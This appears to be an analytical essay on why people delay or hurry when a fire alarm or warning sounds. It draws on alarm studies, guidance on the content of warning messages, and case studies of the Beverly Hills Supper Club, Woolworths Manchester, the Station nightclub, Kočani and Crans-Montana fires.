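If passengers don't know that a bell means "leave", there is no reason to expect them to leave. In *Fire alarm in a public building* (1996), the psychologist Lars Benthorn and the fire engineer Håkan Frantzich asked people about this after playing them an alarm at the IKEA in Helsingborg, Sweden. They recruited 64 customers for what they described as a test of loudspeaker messages, without mentioning fire. Each customer took part alone, wore wireless headphones, and was told to behave as if the sound came from the shop's own speakers.

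A bell rang for ten seconds, and after ten seconds of silence a recorded voice spoke for about 45 seconds. It gave a technical failure as the reason, asked customers to leave by any marked exit, and said that the children from the shop's crèche were already outside, at a shop across the car park. The message then played again. Afterwards the researchers asked what each sound had brought to mind.

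| First association | Bell | Spoken message |
|---|---|---|
| Fire | 12 | 4 |
| Evacuation | 3 | 24 |
| Serious problem, or a general warning | 26 | 28 |
| School bell | 4 | – |
| Mistake or test | 2 | 2 |
| Did not hear it | 6 | – |
| Other or no answer | 11 | 6 |

Fewer than a quarter of the customers connected the bell with a fire or an evacuation. Most of the others thought it was an unspecified warning or an everyday sound such as a telephone. After hearing the spoken message, nearly nine in ten thought of an evacuation, a fire or a serious problem. Hardly anyone thought of fire specifically, since the message hadn't mentioned one. People can understand that they should leave a building without knowing what is wrong.

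Benthorn and Frantzich warn that the bell may have been too quiet in the headphones, and they didn't measure its volume. But few people took a bell for a fire alarm in an earlier British study they cite, so volume probably isn't the only reason for the low figure.

People who understood the message didn't always move. About 31% of the customers stood still until a researcher suggested they do something. Benthorn and Frantzich concede that their instructions may have been unclear, but they think it quite likely that people hesitated to do something unusual in a shop because they might lose face. This is close to Yudkowsky's view of why people sit still in a room filling with smoke.

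Only the customer wearing the headphones could hear the alarm, so it was not common knowledge, and a customer who left through the emergency exit would have looked odd to everyone nearby. If embarrassment affects how people respond to alarms, it should have done so here, and perhaps it did. Yet more than two-thirds of the customers acted without prompting. They took 35 seconds on average, which the researchers considered unrealistically fast, since many of them probably guessed that it was a test.

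### The temporal-three signal

One remedy for an ambiguous bell is to give every building the same distinctive alarm and teach everyone what it means. The temporal-three signal is an attempt at this. It repeats a pattern of three half-second pulses, separated by half-second gaps and followed by a second and a half of silence. The standard fixes the rhythm but not the pitch, so a horn, a bell or an electronic sounder can produce it. Canada's National Building Code requires the signal.

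Hardly anyone recognised the temporal-three pattern in the headphone test described earlier, which Proulx and Laroche (2003) reported to fire engineers in *Recollection, Identification and Perceived Urgency of the Temporal-Three Evacuation Signal*. In their article in *Canadian Consulting Engineer*, Proulx and a colleague warned building designers that many years would pass before every building had the signal, and that building operators would have to teach people its meaning in the meantime.

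An alarm rhythm that people must learn has a weakness in places such as stations and shops, where nobody trains visitors. Most people in the test thought they had heard the pattern before, so hearing it is apparently not enough to learn what it means. Someone who hears it in a shopping centre and then sees nothing happen may even learn that it means nothing.

Some specialists still expect little of an alarm tone by itself. *Using virtual reality to study the effect of information redundancy* (Wang, Rebelo and colleagues, 2023) starts from the premise that the international standard alarm is ineffective at getting people to evacuate, particularly when they are busy with something else. That premise was the reason for the experiment, not its result.

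### Tones against voices

Several later studies compared alarm tones with recorded speech. David Purser, a British fire scientist, first monitored evacuations with voice alarms in a shopping centre, a theatre and a large office building. He then ran an experiment in a university teaching room, using hidden cameras to record how people responded to a sounder, a short spoken message or a long one. In *Comparisons of Evacuation Efficiency and Pre-travel Activity Times* (2010), Purser found that the voice alarms produced shorter and more reliable delays than the sounder, especially among people who were awake but didn't know the building, a description that fits metro passengers well.

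Purser repeated the comparison because recorded announcements had become common since the Newcastle evacuations, and people might have stopped listening to them. Spoken messages still worked better, but this could change if shops and stations keep using the same speakers for routine announcements, such as those about lost property.

Unlike a bell, a spoken message takes time to hear out. Purser's participants tended to listen to the whole message before they moved, and some waited for the first repeat as well. The short message got people moving sooner but less reliably, so a designer has to choose between a quick response from most people and a slightly slower one from nearly everybody. Since a design has to work for the slowest person, the longer message will often be the better choice, provided it isn't padded.

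Purser also found that interactions within groups had a major effect on what people did and how long they took. Times from a single room are therefore hard to generalise, because people in the same room don't respond independently. If one person stands up early, others may follow, which could make the alarm seem much more effective than it is.

The fire specialists disagree about recordings. The article in Canadian Consulting Engineer says that people take a voice more seriously than any other warning, whether it comes from staff or over the speakers, but that recorded messages have proved ineffective and sometimes dangerous. Purser's recordings worked. Both can be true, because an experimenter can make sure that a recording suits the situation, whereas in a real fire the recording dates from before anyone knew where the fire would be. A person with a microphone can change the instruction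 when the smoke moves, but can also freeze, mumble or get it wrong. (A later section deals with fires in which the instructions did harm.)

More recent research has used virtual reality to expose people to smoke and contradictory instructions safely. *A Virtual Reality Experiment on Visual and Auditory Guidance for Egress* (2025) put participants in a simulated road tunnel fire where some of the cues conflicted. They were most likely to rely on the spoken instructions, then on traffic cones and "do not enter" signs, and they often disregarded the exit signs. The researchers concluded that people follow temporary cues, which might carry current information, over permanent signs.

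This may explain part of a voice's advantage over a bell. An exit sign has hung in the same place since the tunnel opened, so a driver can't tell from it whether the exit is safe today. A bell starts ringing when something happens, but it sounds the same whatever set it off. A voice that describes a fire near the east entrance is evidence that somebody has checked what is happening. However, the participants were in no danger and knew it, and someone in a real tunnel also has to leave a car behind. *Evacuation Behavior and Safety Egress Analysis in Tunnel Fires* (Kotsakis, Froudakis and colleagues, 2025) counts the time people take to abandon their vehicles as part of the pre-evacuation time.

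### What a message should contain

The most detailed guidance comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which reviewed 162 sources from engineering and the social sciences. Omori and colleagues, who describe that work, recommend that every warning message cover five topics. The table shows an invented message for a station, with the topics in the order they recommend for longer messages.

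| Topic | What people need to know | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Who is speaking | "This is the station manager." |
| Hazard | Why they should act | "There is a fire in a storeroom, and the smoke is poisonous." |
| Location | Where the danger is | "It is next to platform 2." |
| Instruction | What to do | "Walk up the north stairs to the street." |
| Time | When to do it | "Go now." |

For a very short message, such as a 90-character text, they move the instruction up to second, right after the source, presumably so that someone who only glances at the screen at least learns what to do.

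The topics answer the questions that people work through before they leave. A credible source helps them believe the warning. The hazard and its location show whether the warning concerns them, and the instruction and time tell them what to do and when. With only a bell, people have to find all of this out themselves.

The evidence doesn't show how many seconds each topic saves. When studies contradicted each other, the reviewers sided with the findings that fitted accepted theory and the balance of the evidence, and they left some disagreements unresolved. The list therefore summarises expert judgement rather than the results of experiments that removed one topic at a time and timed the response.

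Timed evacuations support the instruction more than any other part of a message, because the Newcastle passengers moved much sooner when the announcements gave directions. But Proulx and Sime improved several things at once, so the directions may not explain the whole difference. They concluded that a message should also explain what is happening and why people should leave. The IKEA message suggests that a clear instruction can work with only a vague description of the hazard, since "technical failure" was enough for most customers. It also suggests that an instruction can be too vague. The voice told people to use any marked exit, and their choice depended heavily on whether they could see outside. When the emergency exit stood open, 22 of 32 customers used it, compared with 6 of 29 when it was closed. Naming the exit in the message might have reduced this difference.

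Most of the evidence for naming a source comes from research outside buildings. Britain's Fire Protection Association (FPA) says people are more likely to follow evacuation instructions they believe come from a credible authority. The FPA also describes research on mass decontamination, in which responders strip and wash people after a chemical release. When the responders explained what they were doing and why, people saw them as more legitimate and complied more. Omori and colleagues advise using a local and familiar source, and report that firefighters are the most credible source in the United States for any kind of hazard.

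The IKEA recording also addressed a problem that isn't on the list of five. A parent who hears an evacuation message will probably go to the crèche first, which can take them back into the building. The recording said that the children were already out, and where they were, which removed a good reason for not leaving. Fetching family was among the most common first actions in the American survey of real fires described earlier, so a sentence like this, if true, might save more time than a better description of the hazard.

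Omori and colleagues also recommend using short, simple sentences and repeating the full message at least once, at intervals. Repetition may delay people, since Purser found that some wait for the repeat, but the delay is short. The invented station message takes about 15 seconds to read aloud, so someone who waits to hear it twice loses about half a minute, while the Newcastle passengers who had only a bell lost more than eight minutes.

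### How much the sound does

The tone is still useful. Omori and colleagues distinguish an alert, which gets people's attention, from a warning, which tells them what is happening and what to do, and they think an effective system needs both. A bell alone provides only the alert, but without an alert people may miss the beginning of the message or all of it. A pulsing sound can also make a situation seem urgent.

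A tone can do more if people have already been told what to do when they hear it. The Newcastle passengers already had their shoes and coats on, yet they took more than three times as long to respond to a bell as most of Proulx's apartment residents who heard one. The comparison is rough, because the residents were at home in Canada and the passengers were changing trains in England. But the residents had been given a memo and printed instructions, and it's hard to see what else would make people leave an apartment sooner than a station.

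Advance knowledge does not guarantee belief, as the airport porters showed, but a spoken message can give people a reason to think that this time is different. In the station, it was common knowledge that the bell was ringing, and people began to leave promptly once somebody told them what to do.

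## Diners and audiences who stayed: Beverly Hills Supper Club and Woolworths

The passengers in the Newcastle station were on their way somewhere, and most moved quickly once someone told them where to go. Diners and theatre audiences have settled in for an hour or two and expect staff to look after them. The fires at the Beverly Hills Supper Club in Kentucky in 1977 and at Woolworths in Manchester in 1979 are both used as examples of people staying in their seats too long. In both fires, the warning came so late that it's hard to tell how much this delay mattered.

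### How the warning reached the Cabaret Room

A fire on 28 May 1977 killed 165 people at the Beverly Hills Supper Club in Southgate, Kentucky, a sprawling complex of dining rooms, bars and party rooms with a large theatre called the Cabaret Room. *Where the Smoke Was Coming From* (Young, 2024) reconstructs the evening from 344 statements to the Kentucky State Police and from the official investigation by the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA).

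The fire began in the Zebra Room, a small function room near the entrance.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8.30 pm | A wedding party leaves the Zebra Room |
| 8.40 pm | A member of staff finishes tidying the room and leaves |
| 8.45–8.50 pm | Staff find the fire |
| 9.00 pm | Someone tells the banquet captain upstairs, who starts sending guests out |
| 9.01 pm | Someone calls the emergency services |
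| 9.04 pm | Firefighters arrive at the front of the club |
| 9.06 pm | A busboy announces the fire from the stage of the Cabaret Room |
| 9.20 pm | Fire has engulfed the Cabaret Room, and nobody else is likely to get out unaided |

The Cabaret Room audience therefore heard about the fire 16 to 21 minutes after staff found it, and two minutes after the fire department arrived. These times are estimates. The police statements put the busboy's announcement between 8.45 and 9.10, and the investigators settled on 9.06. Massasoit Library's *Major American Fires* puts an early event involving staff at 8.56. If staff found the fire then, the audience heard about it roughly ten minutes later.

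The club had no fire alarm, according to FireRescue1, a news site for firefighters, so the warning spread by word of mouth. In the main dining room, a busboy told a couple to leave, but their server told them to sit down, then told them to leave after all. Manila Poer, a cleaner, smelled smoke and assumed someone had dropped a cigarette into a bin of paper towels. By the time she had checked all nine toilets, a mass evacuation was under way. Her guess was reasonable in a club full of smokers. Guests had complained about a smoky dining room at 7.00 and again at 7.30, more than an hour before the fire.

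Walter Bailey, the 18-year-old busboy who warned the Cabaret Room, took a microphone during the opening comedy act and told the audience that the club was on fire. WCPO (2017), a Cincinnati television station, reports that he bypassed reluctant superiors to do so, and that many people credit him with saving hundreds of lives. Norma Lou Mitchell, a witness, later said he had seemed like part of the act, according to *The Deadliest Fires in US History*, a blog post from the fire equipment company QRFS.

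Bailey's announcement was about as public as a warning can be, but all that became common knowledge was that a young man on stage had said there was a fire. Anyone who took this for a joke had no reason to leave.

It's unclear how many people took it that way. A grand jury concluded in 1978 that Cabaret Room patrons "failed to react and remained seated" until conditions in the room made the danger obvious, according to a newspaper chronology reproduced in US Deadly Events' *1977 — May 28, Beverly Hills Supper Club Fire, Southgate, Kentucky*. This can't be true of everyone. The investigators estimated that more than 1,200 people were in the room, which the fire marshal had approved for 617. Even if all 165 of the dead were among them, more than 1,000 got out.

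They had 14 minutes at most, and many had much less. As the audience left, thick smoke and flames quickly filled the room and cut off two of its three exits, according to NFPA Journal's *Dinner Disaster* (2021). Someone who waited a few minutes to see whether Bailey was serious might have had to share the last exit with hundreds of others.

### Whether the diners at Woolworths stayed to finish their meals

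A fire at the Woolworths store in central Manchester on 8 May 1979 killed nine customers and one employee. According to a popular account in *Woolworths Manchester fire* on Kris Yotam's wiki, people in the restaurant refused to leave despite alarms, requests from staff and visible smoke, and some kept queuing at an abandoned till. A woman told Mancunian Matters she remembered reading in a newspaper about a man who had to be dragged out because he wanted to finish his meal. Grace (2021) uses the fire to argue against Yudkowsky's view of alarms, but isn't sure that the story of people waiting to pay is well supported.

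The investigations describe events differently. Foster, who investigated the fire for the store's insurers, describes it in *Fire at Woolworths Manchester, 8 May 1979*. At 1.25 pm a contractor on a ladder saw flames on the second floor, behind a row of wardrobes that hid a stack of foam-filled furniture from customers. The 208-seat restaurant was on the same floor. Within about two minutes, a layer of smoke two metres deep had spread under the ceiling across the whole floor. People were already leaving the restaurant by then. Nine customers collapsed and died very close to a fire escape staircase.

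The insurers had an interest in showing that the evacuation started promptly, but *Case Studies of Fires in Retail Buildings* (Bennetts, 1996) gives a similar account. The store had no automatic fire detection, so a person had to set off the alarm, and confusion over a message from the manager delayed this. The psychologist David Canter (1996), in *An Overview of Behaviour in Fires*, quotes a relief telephone operator who thought a man had shouted that there was a fight on the second floor, and who carried on working. A member of staff eventually broke the glass on an alarm point. Bennetts reports that most people had already left the first and second floors by then.

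Most of the customers had left before the alarm sounded, so they didn't ignore it. For anyone still in the restaurant, it probably sounded too late to be much use. The fire had cut off two of the three staircases on that floor, and smoke was getting into the third because people kept opening the door. Some of those who died had left the restaurant but couldn't find the nearby stairs in the smoke. The Woolworths Museum's *Carelessness, complacency ... catastrophe* says that once the foam was burning, people had less than a minute to reach safety. The store had locked some of its exits to stop shoplifters, but the inquiry found that this did not directly contribute to the deaths.

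People could die in such a fire without delaying unusually long. Most of Proulx's apartment residents who heard the bell took about two and a half minutes to start leaving, which would have been too long here even if the alarm had sounded the moment the contractor saw flames. The official response focused on the furniture. In 1980 the Home Secretary, William Whitelaw, accepted the official report's recommendations and promised regulations on the display of foam-filled furniture in shops (Hansard, 1980).

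Some of the most vivid details in the popular account of the Manchester fire closely resemble events at other fires. In 1960, a fire killed 11 people at Henderson's, a department store in Liverpool. Canter quotes a cashier there who had a queue of people waiting to pay when the lights went out. The Woolworths Museum describes a 1973 fire at the Woolworths in Colchester, where nobody was hurt and an elderly woman insisted on finishing a pot of tea she had paid for. People retelling the Manchester story may have mixed these fires up.

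Some people in Manchester did carry on with lunch. One shopper saw smoke and a small flame, took it for a chip pan fire in the kitchen, and went on chatting to her mother. The story of the man who wanted to finish his meal may also be true, but if somebody dragged him out, he probably wasn't one of the ten who died.

### Customers, guests and staff

Canter explains this kind of behaviour by people's roles in a place, which shape their goals and come with rules about what they are expected to do. Diners order, eat and pay, in that order, and rarely break off halfway. Canter calls such a sequence a script, and thinks that people in the middle of one respond more slowly to a fire because they expect to finish it first.

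Roles also determine who is expected to decide that there is an emergency. Customers leave this to staff, and junior staff leave it to senior staff. A diner who smells burning can assume that it comes from the kitchen and that the cooks are dealing with it. If the staff don't realise that customers are relying on them, everyone can wait for someone else. But Canter reports that people often leave quickly once they get appropriate information.

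In Canter's model, a person who receives a cue either ignores it or investigates. People who realise there is a fire then give instructions, explore further or withdraw, and finally leave, fight the fire, warn others or wait. Their role affects which they choose. In the fires Canter reviewed, people at home tended to check for themselves even after being told about the fire. Nurses took instructions from senior nurses and helped patients. Hotel guests often went back to their rooms, got dressed and collected their valuables.

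People can keep following a building's everyday rules during a fire. Canter describes a study in which Edelman and colleagues questioned 22 people about a nursing home fire. Sixteen had left by the central stairs, which took them towards the fire, although emergency exits were within feet of their rooms. On an ordinary day, residents who used those exits set off an alarm and were severely reprimanded. The reprimands were only part of the reason, because staff had also told people to leave, which residents took to mean by the central stairs, and some people followed others.

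Canter classified what people did before they decided to leave, using witness statements and interviews from four fires in public buildings. One was at Summerland, a recreation complex on the Isle of Man. The table gives each kind of action as a percentage of all actions recorded at that fire. A few pointless actions make up the rest.

| Fire | Actions | Effective | Ignored or delayed | Misinterpreted | Incautious |
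|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Henderson's, 1960 | 89 | 48% | 16% | 16% | 18% |
| Summerland, 1973 | 404 | 54% | 15% | 22% | 7% |
| Beverly Hills, 1977 | 65 | 51% | 26% | 17% | 3% |
| Woolworths, 1979 | 75 | 68% | 15% | 5% | 11% |

Despite its reputation, Woolworths had the largest share of effective actions, such as warning others, fetching an extinguisher and calling the fire brigade. Beverly Hills had the largest share of delays. One waitress there saw smoke in the front bar and thought it was peculiar, but went on to the Zebra Room.

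These figures describe actions rather than people, and they come from witnesses who survived. The researchers also knew that there had been a fire, so the waitress's decision to carry on counts as a delay, although it would have been the right decision on most nights.

### Late warning, hidden fire and blocked exits

Much of what happened in these two fires can be explained without a theory of roles. People who don't know about a fire go on eating or watching the show, whatever their role. At Beverly Hills, the Zebra Room was empty and at the other end of a long hall from the Cabaret Room. At Woolworths, wardrobes hid the flames, and the smoke then spread faster than most people can put on a coat and find a staircase. In both buildings the fire cut off most of the exits. These facts probably account for most of the deaths.

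But roles may help explain why the warnings were late. Bailey had to bypass his superiors to reach the stage. At Woolworths, raising the alarm depended on messages passed between the manager and the telephone operators, and this broke down when one word was misheard. At Henderson's, a supervisor told a cashier to collect the money from her till before leaving. Staff in all these places were doing their ordinary jobs when it would have been most useful to get everyone out.

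The best evidence for the role account comes from people who had been told about the fire and could still leave. A waitress at Henderson's told a customer about the fire and asked her to go. The customer banged her stick on the floor, said it was disgusting and demanded to see the manager. She still wouldn't leave as thicker smoke came into the restaurant. Late warning, a hidden fire and blocked exits can't explain her refusal. She was behaving like a customer with a complaint, and she wanted to hear from someone more senior than a waitress. However, this is only one case, and witnesses are more likely to remember and repeat a story like hers than one about a customer who got up and left.

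Staff behavior at Beverly Hills provides some further support. Young found that servers described going back for the people at "their" tables, while seven employees mentioned fetching their purses but nothing about customers. Several of the seven were cocktail waitresses and one was a cashier, so they had no tables of their own. In the questionnaire that the NFPA investigation reported, 86% of customers said an employee had helped them find the exit they used.

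However, this account is too flexible to predict how an audience will respond. Most of the Cabaret Room audience got out, and we can explain that by saying that Bailey had a uniform, a microphone and a stage. If they had ignored him, we could have said just as plausibly that a busboy lacked the standing to stop a show. To test the account, a researcher would have to get a junior employee and a manager to read the same message to similar audiences, without smoke or other cues that might get people moving anyway.

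Roles and embarrassment are also hard to separate. Canter thinks that people in groups play down a risk partly to avoid losing face if there turns out to be no danger. This is close to Yudkowsky's explanation, and walking out of a restaurant without paying is embarrassing because it breaks a rule. But Canter adds that families with an obvious leader may follow that person instead of watching one another. If so, one trusted person getting up may sometimes be enough to make a group leave, without a signal that makes it acceptable for everyone to go.

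Embarrassment also doesn't explain everything people did when an alarm was working. In the nursing home, six people who heard the bell didn't think it meant fire and did nothing, and one person closed the door to shut out the noise. Fear of looking panicky is not why someone would do this in their own room.

### How often people panic

The grand jury described the Beverly Hills audience as sitting still, but also blamed the deaths on the victims' "panic". A crowd can sit still and then panic, but staying seated after someone announces a fire is the opposite of what people usually mean by panic.

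Researchers use the word "panic" more narrowly than grand juries do. Whiting's review quotes a 1968 definition of panic as fear-driven flight that is non-rational, non-adaptive and non-social, and that reduces the group's chances of escape. Being frightened or running from a fire isn't enough to meet that definition. Whiting adds that most behaviour people call panic is an entirely rational response to a rare and threatening situation, even if it looks illogical from a distance.

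By this standard, researchers hardly ever find panic. The American fire researcher John Bryan surveyed guests after two large hotel fires and found none. The guests knocked on one another's doors and let people into safer rooms. Canter reviewed these and other American case studies and says that irrational responses "are never recorded". Canter argues that the sequence of events in a fire can be explained without them. Young reviewed the literature and concludes that group panic does not exist in evacuations.

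That last conclusion is too strong. Most of the evidence comes from survivors, who may not want to say that they pushed someone aside. The definition also excludes some dangerous behaviour. If a hundred people push towards the only exit they can see through the smoke, each may be acting rationally, but they can still crush the people in front. *Panic and the Breakdown of Social Order* (Johnson, 1987) uses Beverly Hills as one of three case studies, along with the surge at a 1979 concert by The Who and a run on an Ohio bank. Johnson argues that when social order breaks down, people become selfish and aggressive because they conclude that the normal rules of civility no longer apply, not because they have become irrational.

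Holding back a warning is a poor way to prevent a crush at the doors, because it leaves the same number of people less time to use the same exits. If the Cabaret Room had to be empty by 9.20, about 40 people would have had to leave each minute after a warning at 8.50. After Bailey's announcement at 9.06, the figure was about 86 a minute, even before the fire cut off two of the exits. The delay therefore made a crush more likely. It is not clear why Bailey's superiors were reluctant, so the fire is not a proven case of managers withholding a warning for fear of panic.

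The NFPA's 1981 Life Safety Code began requiring alarms and sprinklers in large places of assembly, partly because of what investigators found at Beverly Hills. An alarm would have reached the Cabaret Room much sooner than Bailey did. But judging by the Newcastle station, a bell alone might have left much of the audience waiting for someone to tell them what it meant.

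## The Station nightclub and recent club fires: fast reactions, too little time

On 20 February 2003, a fire at the Station, a nightclub in West Warwick, Rhode Island, killed 100 people. Unlike the Beverly Hills fire, which burned in an empty room for some time before anyone told the audience, it started beside the band, in full view of the crowd. Most people noticed it at once, and most were heading for the exits within about half a minute, before the alarm sounded.

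### The first ninety seconds

The band's fireworks ignited polyurethane foam on the walls around the stage. A television cameraman was filming in the club, so the NIST investigators could time most events to within two seconds. In *Report of the Technical Investigation of The Station Nightclub Fire* (2005), Grosshandler, Bryner and colleagues combined this footage with photographs and eyewitness statements. The table shows times from the moment the foam ignited.

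| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −8 | The fireworks start |
| 0 | The first flames appear on the wall |
| 11 | Band members notice the fire |
| 18 | The cameraman starts to leave |
| 24 | The first customers recognise the danger |
| 30 | The band stops playing, and most of the crowd starts to leave |
| 32 | Flames stretch right across the ceiling above the stage |
| 41 | The alarm sounds and its strobe lights flash |
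| 71 | The cameraman gets outside |
| About 90 | People jam the main exit, and conditions near the stage become deadly |
| 248 | The last recorded escape through a window of the main bar |
| 321 | A fire engine is at the scene |

NIST used experiments and computer models to estimate when conditions became deadly, because a criminal investigation kept it from taking any material from the site. It rebuilt the stage area in a laboratory with purchased foam. Less than 90 seconds after the foam caught fire, the air at head height was lethal five and a half metres away. A simulation of the whole club gave a similar time for anyone standing on the dance floor or in two of the side rooms, and people close to the floor would not have survived much longer. The club's own foam may have burned somewhat differently, but the estimate fits the footage, which shows thick black smoke coming out of the windows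 at 90 seconds.

Other parts of the building stayed survivable for longer. People were still climbing out of the main bar's windows after four minutes, and some of those stuck in the front doorway got free after about five and a half.

Someone called the emergency services less than 40 seconds after the foam caught fire. The first fire engine arrived within five minutes of that call, but most of the deaths had already occurred by then.

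### What people thought the flames were

*The Station Nightclub Fire* (Fahy, 2013) presents an analysis by Fahy, Proulx and Jennifer Flynn of witness statements from 355 people, including 325 customers. At least 455 people were in the club, and the statements come from nearly every known survivor. The researchers filled in a questionnaire for each witness using what that person had told the police. The police were collecting evidence for court cases, so many witnesses never mentioned what the researchers wanted to know, and the totals differ between questions.

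Of the 277 people whose statements describe how they became aware of the fire, 90% noticed it immediately. Another 5% learned of it from other people's reactions, 3% heard about it from friends or others, and 1% noticed because the music stopped.

Many people who noticed the flames did not take them seriously at first. Among 191 people whose first impression is known, 54% thought the situation was serious. Another 42%, or about 80 people, thought that the fire was part of the performance, that someone would put it out, that it would burn itself out or that it wasn't too bad. The analysis doesn't separate these answers, so at most about 80 of the 191 took the flames for part of the show, and probably far fewer did. The people who died gave no statements, though, and some of them may have made the same mistake.

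Slightly more than half of those who took the fire seriously said they decided to leave immediately, which is about 58 of the 191, or 30%. Yet the footage shows most of the crowd starting to leave by the time the band stopped, so many people must have changed their minds within seconds. They had good reason to, because the flames spread from one wall to the ceiling above the stage in half a minute. People may also have realized when the band stopped that the fire wasn't part of the act. But the band stopped within two seconds of the flames crossing the ceiling, so the footage can't show whether the flames or the band's stopping prompted them to leave.

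Yudkowsky's account doesn't fit this hesitation well. Much of the crowd was watching the same stage, so the flames were about as public as an alarm. People disagreed about what the flames meant, and at a concert with fireworks, it was sensible to guess at first that they were part of the show. Some people may have watched their neighbours for a few seconds before moving, but embarrassment didn't keep the crowd in place for long.

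Obligations to friends and family are another possible cause of delay. Aguirre, Torres and colleagues (2011) studied 179 groups at the club, using police files, documents from the state attorney general and newspaper reports. They tested the "normative" explanation of crowd behaviour, which holds that people in danger still act as members of groups with duties to one another. Their regression related each group's characteristics to how many of its members died or were injured. Other researchers cite this work to support the view that people gather with their companions when they evacuate. Simulations of the Station fire suggest that such close ties slow the whole evacuation.

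But searching for companions probably caused little of the initial delay here. Of the 153 people in Fahy's analysis who had come with others and addressed this in their statements, 124 were already with their group, and only 13 tried to find someone who was missing. Group ties could still have slowed people later, since a group that insists on staying together can move only as fast as its slowest member, and 21 people reported getting separated on the way out.

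### What the alarm added

The alarm sounded 17 seconds after the first customers recognised the danger and 11 seconds after most of the crowd began to leave, so it can't have started the evacuation. Nothing in the footage suggests that it made people leave faster. In Fahy's analysis, 23 people said they never heard the alarm.

The alarm could have been more useful to people who couldn't see the stage. When the fire started, 28 of the witnesses were in the rear bar or dart room and 14 were in the back hallway. But anyone there who learned of the fire from the alarm had less than 50 seconds to get through the main exit before it jammed.

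The Station fire therefore provides very little evidence about whether people obey alarms, because most of the crowd was already leaving when the alarm sounded. The alarm responded to heat, which took longer to reach a detector than the several hundred people facing the stage took to see the fire. Detectors are most useful in fires like the one at Beverly Hills, which started in an empty room.

An alarm that sounded as soon as the foam caught fire might have helped. It would have given people a second sign of danger besides the flames, making it harder to believe they were part of the show. At best, it would have saved the half minute people spent realizing the fire was real.

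### How much an instant response would have helped

Half a minute was a third of the available safe egress time near the stage, but the exits limited escape more. The main entrance had double doors on the outside, but everyone leaving through it first had to pass through a single door inside. Grosshandler and colleagues estimate that 56% to 66% of the people in the club tried to leave this way, which is 255 to 300 people if 455 were there.

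Only 127 of the survivors in Fahy's analysis got out through the front door. If they all left in the minute between when the crowd started to move and when the doorway jammed, about two people a second went through the door. The real rate was probably lower, because rescuers pulled some people out of the pile afterwards.

The table uses this rate to compare roughly what different changes might have achieved. It assumes that people keep leaving through the door at the same rate for as long as the room is survivable.

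| Situation | Time for people to get through | People through the front |
|---|---|---|
| Most people start at 30 seconds, as they did | 60 seconds | 127 |
| Everyone starts the moment the foam catches | 90 seconds | About 190 |
| People start at 30 seconds, with two such doors | 60 seconds | About 250 |
| People start at 30 seconds, with sprinklers | At least 4.5 minutes | All 255 to 300 |

An instant response would have let about 60 more people out through the front door. That could have saved many lives, but 65 to 110 of the people who wanted to use that door would still have been inside. Some of them would have found another way out, as others did that night. The estimate of 60 is generous, because the door might have jammed sooner if everyone had rushed to it at once.

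The figure for sprinklers comes from an experiment in which NIST burned the same kind of foam in its rebuilt stage area with a sprinkler system running. Conditions at head height stayed survivable throughout the test, which lasted more than five minutes. The Station had no sprinklers. With them, a crowd could have hesitated for two minutes and still got out.

More than three-quarters of the people in the club survived, many of them because they moved quickly. Anyone on the dance floor who took as long to start leaving as most of Proulx's apartment residents would have died there, and the Newcastle passengers who had only a bell took even longer.

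People could also have made better use of the other exits. A further 62 survivors tried the front door but couldn't get through, and most of them then found a window or another door. About 100 survivors in all left through windows. Of the 75 witnesses who had been near the stage or on the dance floor, only seven used the door beside the stage. Thirteen people mentioned a bouncer blocking the way to that door, perhaps still enforcing an everyday rule about who could use it. About three in ten people were at the club for the first time and may have known only the door they came in by. Five staff members said they had received no training in emergency procedures.

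### Kočani: one usable exit

A fire on 16 March 2025 at Pulse, a nightclub in Kočani, North Macedonia, killed 63 people. About 650 people were at a hip-hop concert there when indoor fireworks set the ceiling alight.

In the videos and survivors' accounts, some people tried to put the fire out, some stood watching them, and others left. One survivor described shouting at a group of youngsters to get out, and they laughed. A member of the band told everyone to leave, but added that the band would be back. This announcement publicly gave permission to leave to anyone who was waiting for it, but it also made the fire sound like a short interruption.

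There was some delay in Kočani, but the building could not have emptied quickly anyway. Inspectors found only one usable exit. The back door was locked, had no handle on the inside, and was covered with plasterboard. At the rate estimated for the Station's front door, 650 people would need more than five minutes to get through one door, even if they all set off together and nobody fell. The inspectors also found no working fire alarm and only one extinguisher.

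Responsibility for this is still in dispute. *Суђење за трагедију у Кочанима* (2026), in the Serbian newspaper Политика, reports that experts told the court that not even the most basic safety conditions existed. In October 2026, however, a construction expert proposed by the club's owner testified that the club followed its technical documentation and that the physical condition of the building did not cause the fire, according to SkopjeDiem's *Kochani Fire Trial* (2026). Even if the building's condition did not cause the fire, that would not settle much, because the number of doors determined how many people could get out after fireworks lit the ceiling.

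In May 2026 a court gave three police officers suspended sentences for abusing their positions. The main trial was still hearing defence witnesses on 30 November, and the defendants deny the charges. Families complained that day about the conduct of some of the lawyers. According to *Овде ќе има 700 степени, видете го дечкото како си се шета* (2026), on the Macedonian news site Република, one lawyer had remarked on the lad strolling around the disco when it was going to be 700 degrees in there. The remark shows how much hindsight distorts these judgements. The lad didn't know how hot the club would get, and strolling under a burning ceiling looks absurd to someone who does.

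### Crans-Montana: the guests who filmed

A fire at Le Constellation, a bar in the Swiss resort of Crans-Montana, killed 41 people in the early hours of 1 January 2026. Beatrice Pilloud, the attorney general of the canton of Valais, said the next day that the fire probably started when people held bottles topped with sparklers too close to the ceiling (DW, 2026). Many guests were in the basement, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described people frantically trying to escape up narrow stairs.

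Videos from inside the bar led to widespread criticism online. IBTimes UK's *Swiss Bar Fire Tragedy* quotes a writer who thought the urge to record had become strong enough "to override instincts programmed into humans". The headline describes guests dancing and filming "instead of fleeing".

Some guests did film the fire. NBC News' *What we know about the Swiss ski resort fire* describes a video that NBC journalists traced to the inside of the bar. Flames were already on the ceiling and debris was dripping down while some onlookers held up their phones and others danced or kept talking over the music. But Proto Thema's *What Photos and Videos Reveal* (2026) describes another video in which people shout and begin rushing towards the stairs, and includes a post about young people trying to put out the flames at the start.

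The videos are poor evidence of how most guests behaved, because guests who ran for the stairs as soon as they saw the flames didn't film the ceiling. A short clip also can't show how long the person filming stayed. At the Station, the first customers took 24 seconds to recognise the danger, and that crowd reacted quickly compared with most evacuations. A 20-second clip of people dancing under a burning ceiling would therefore be consistent with an equally fast response.

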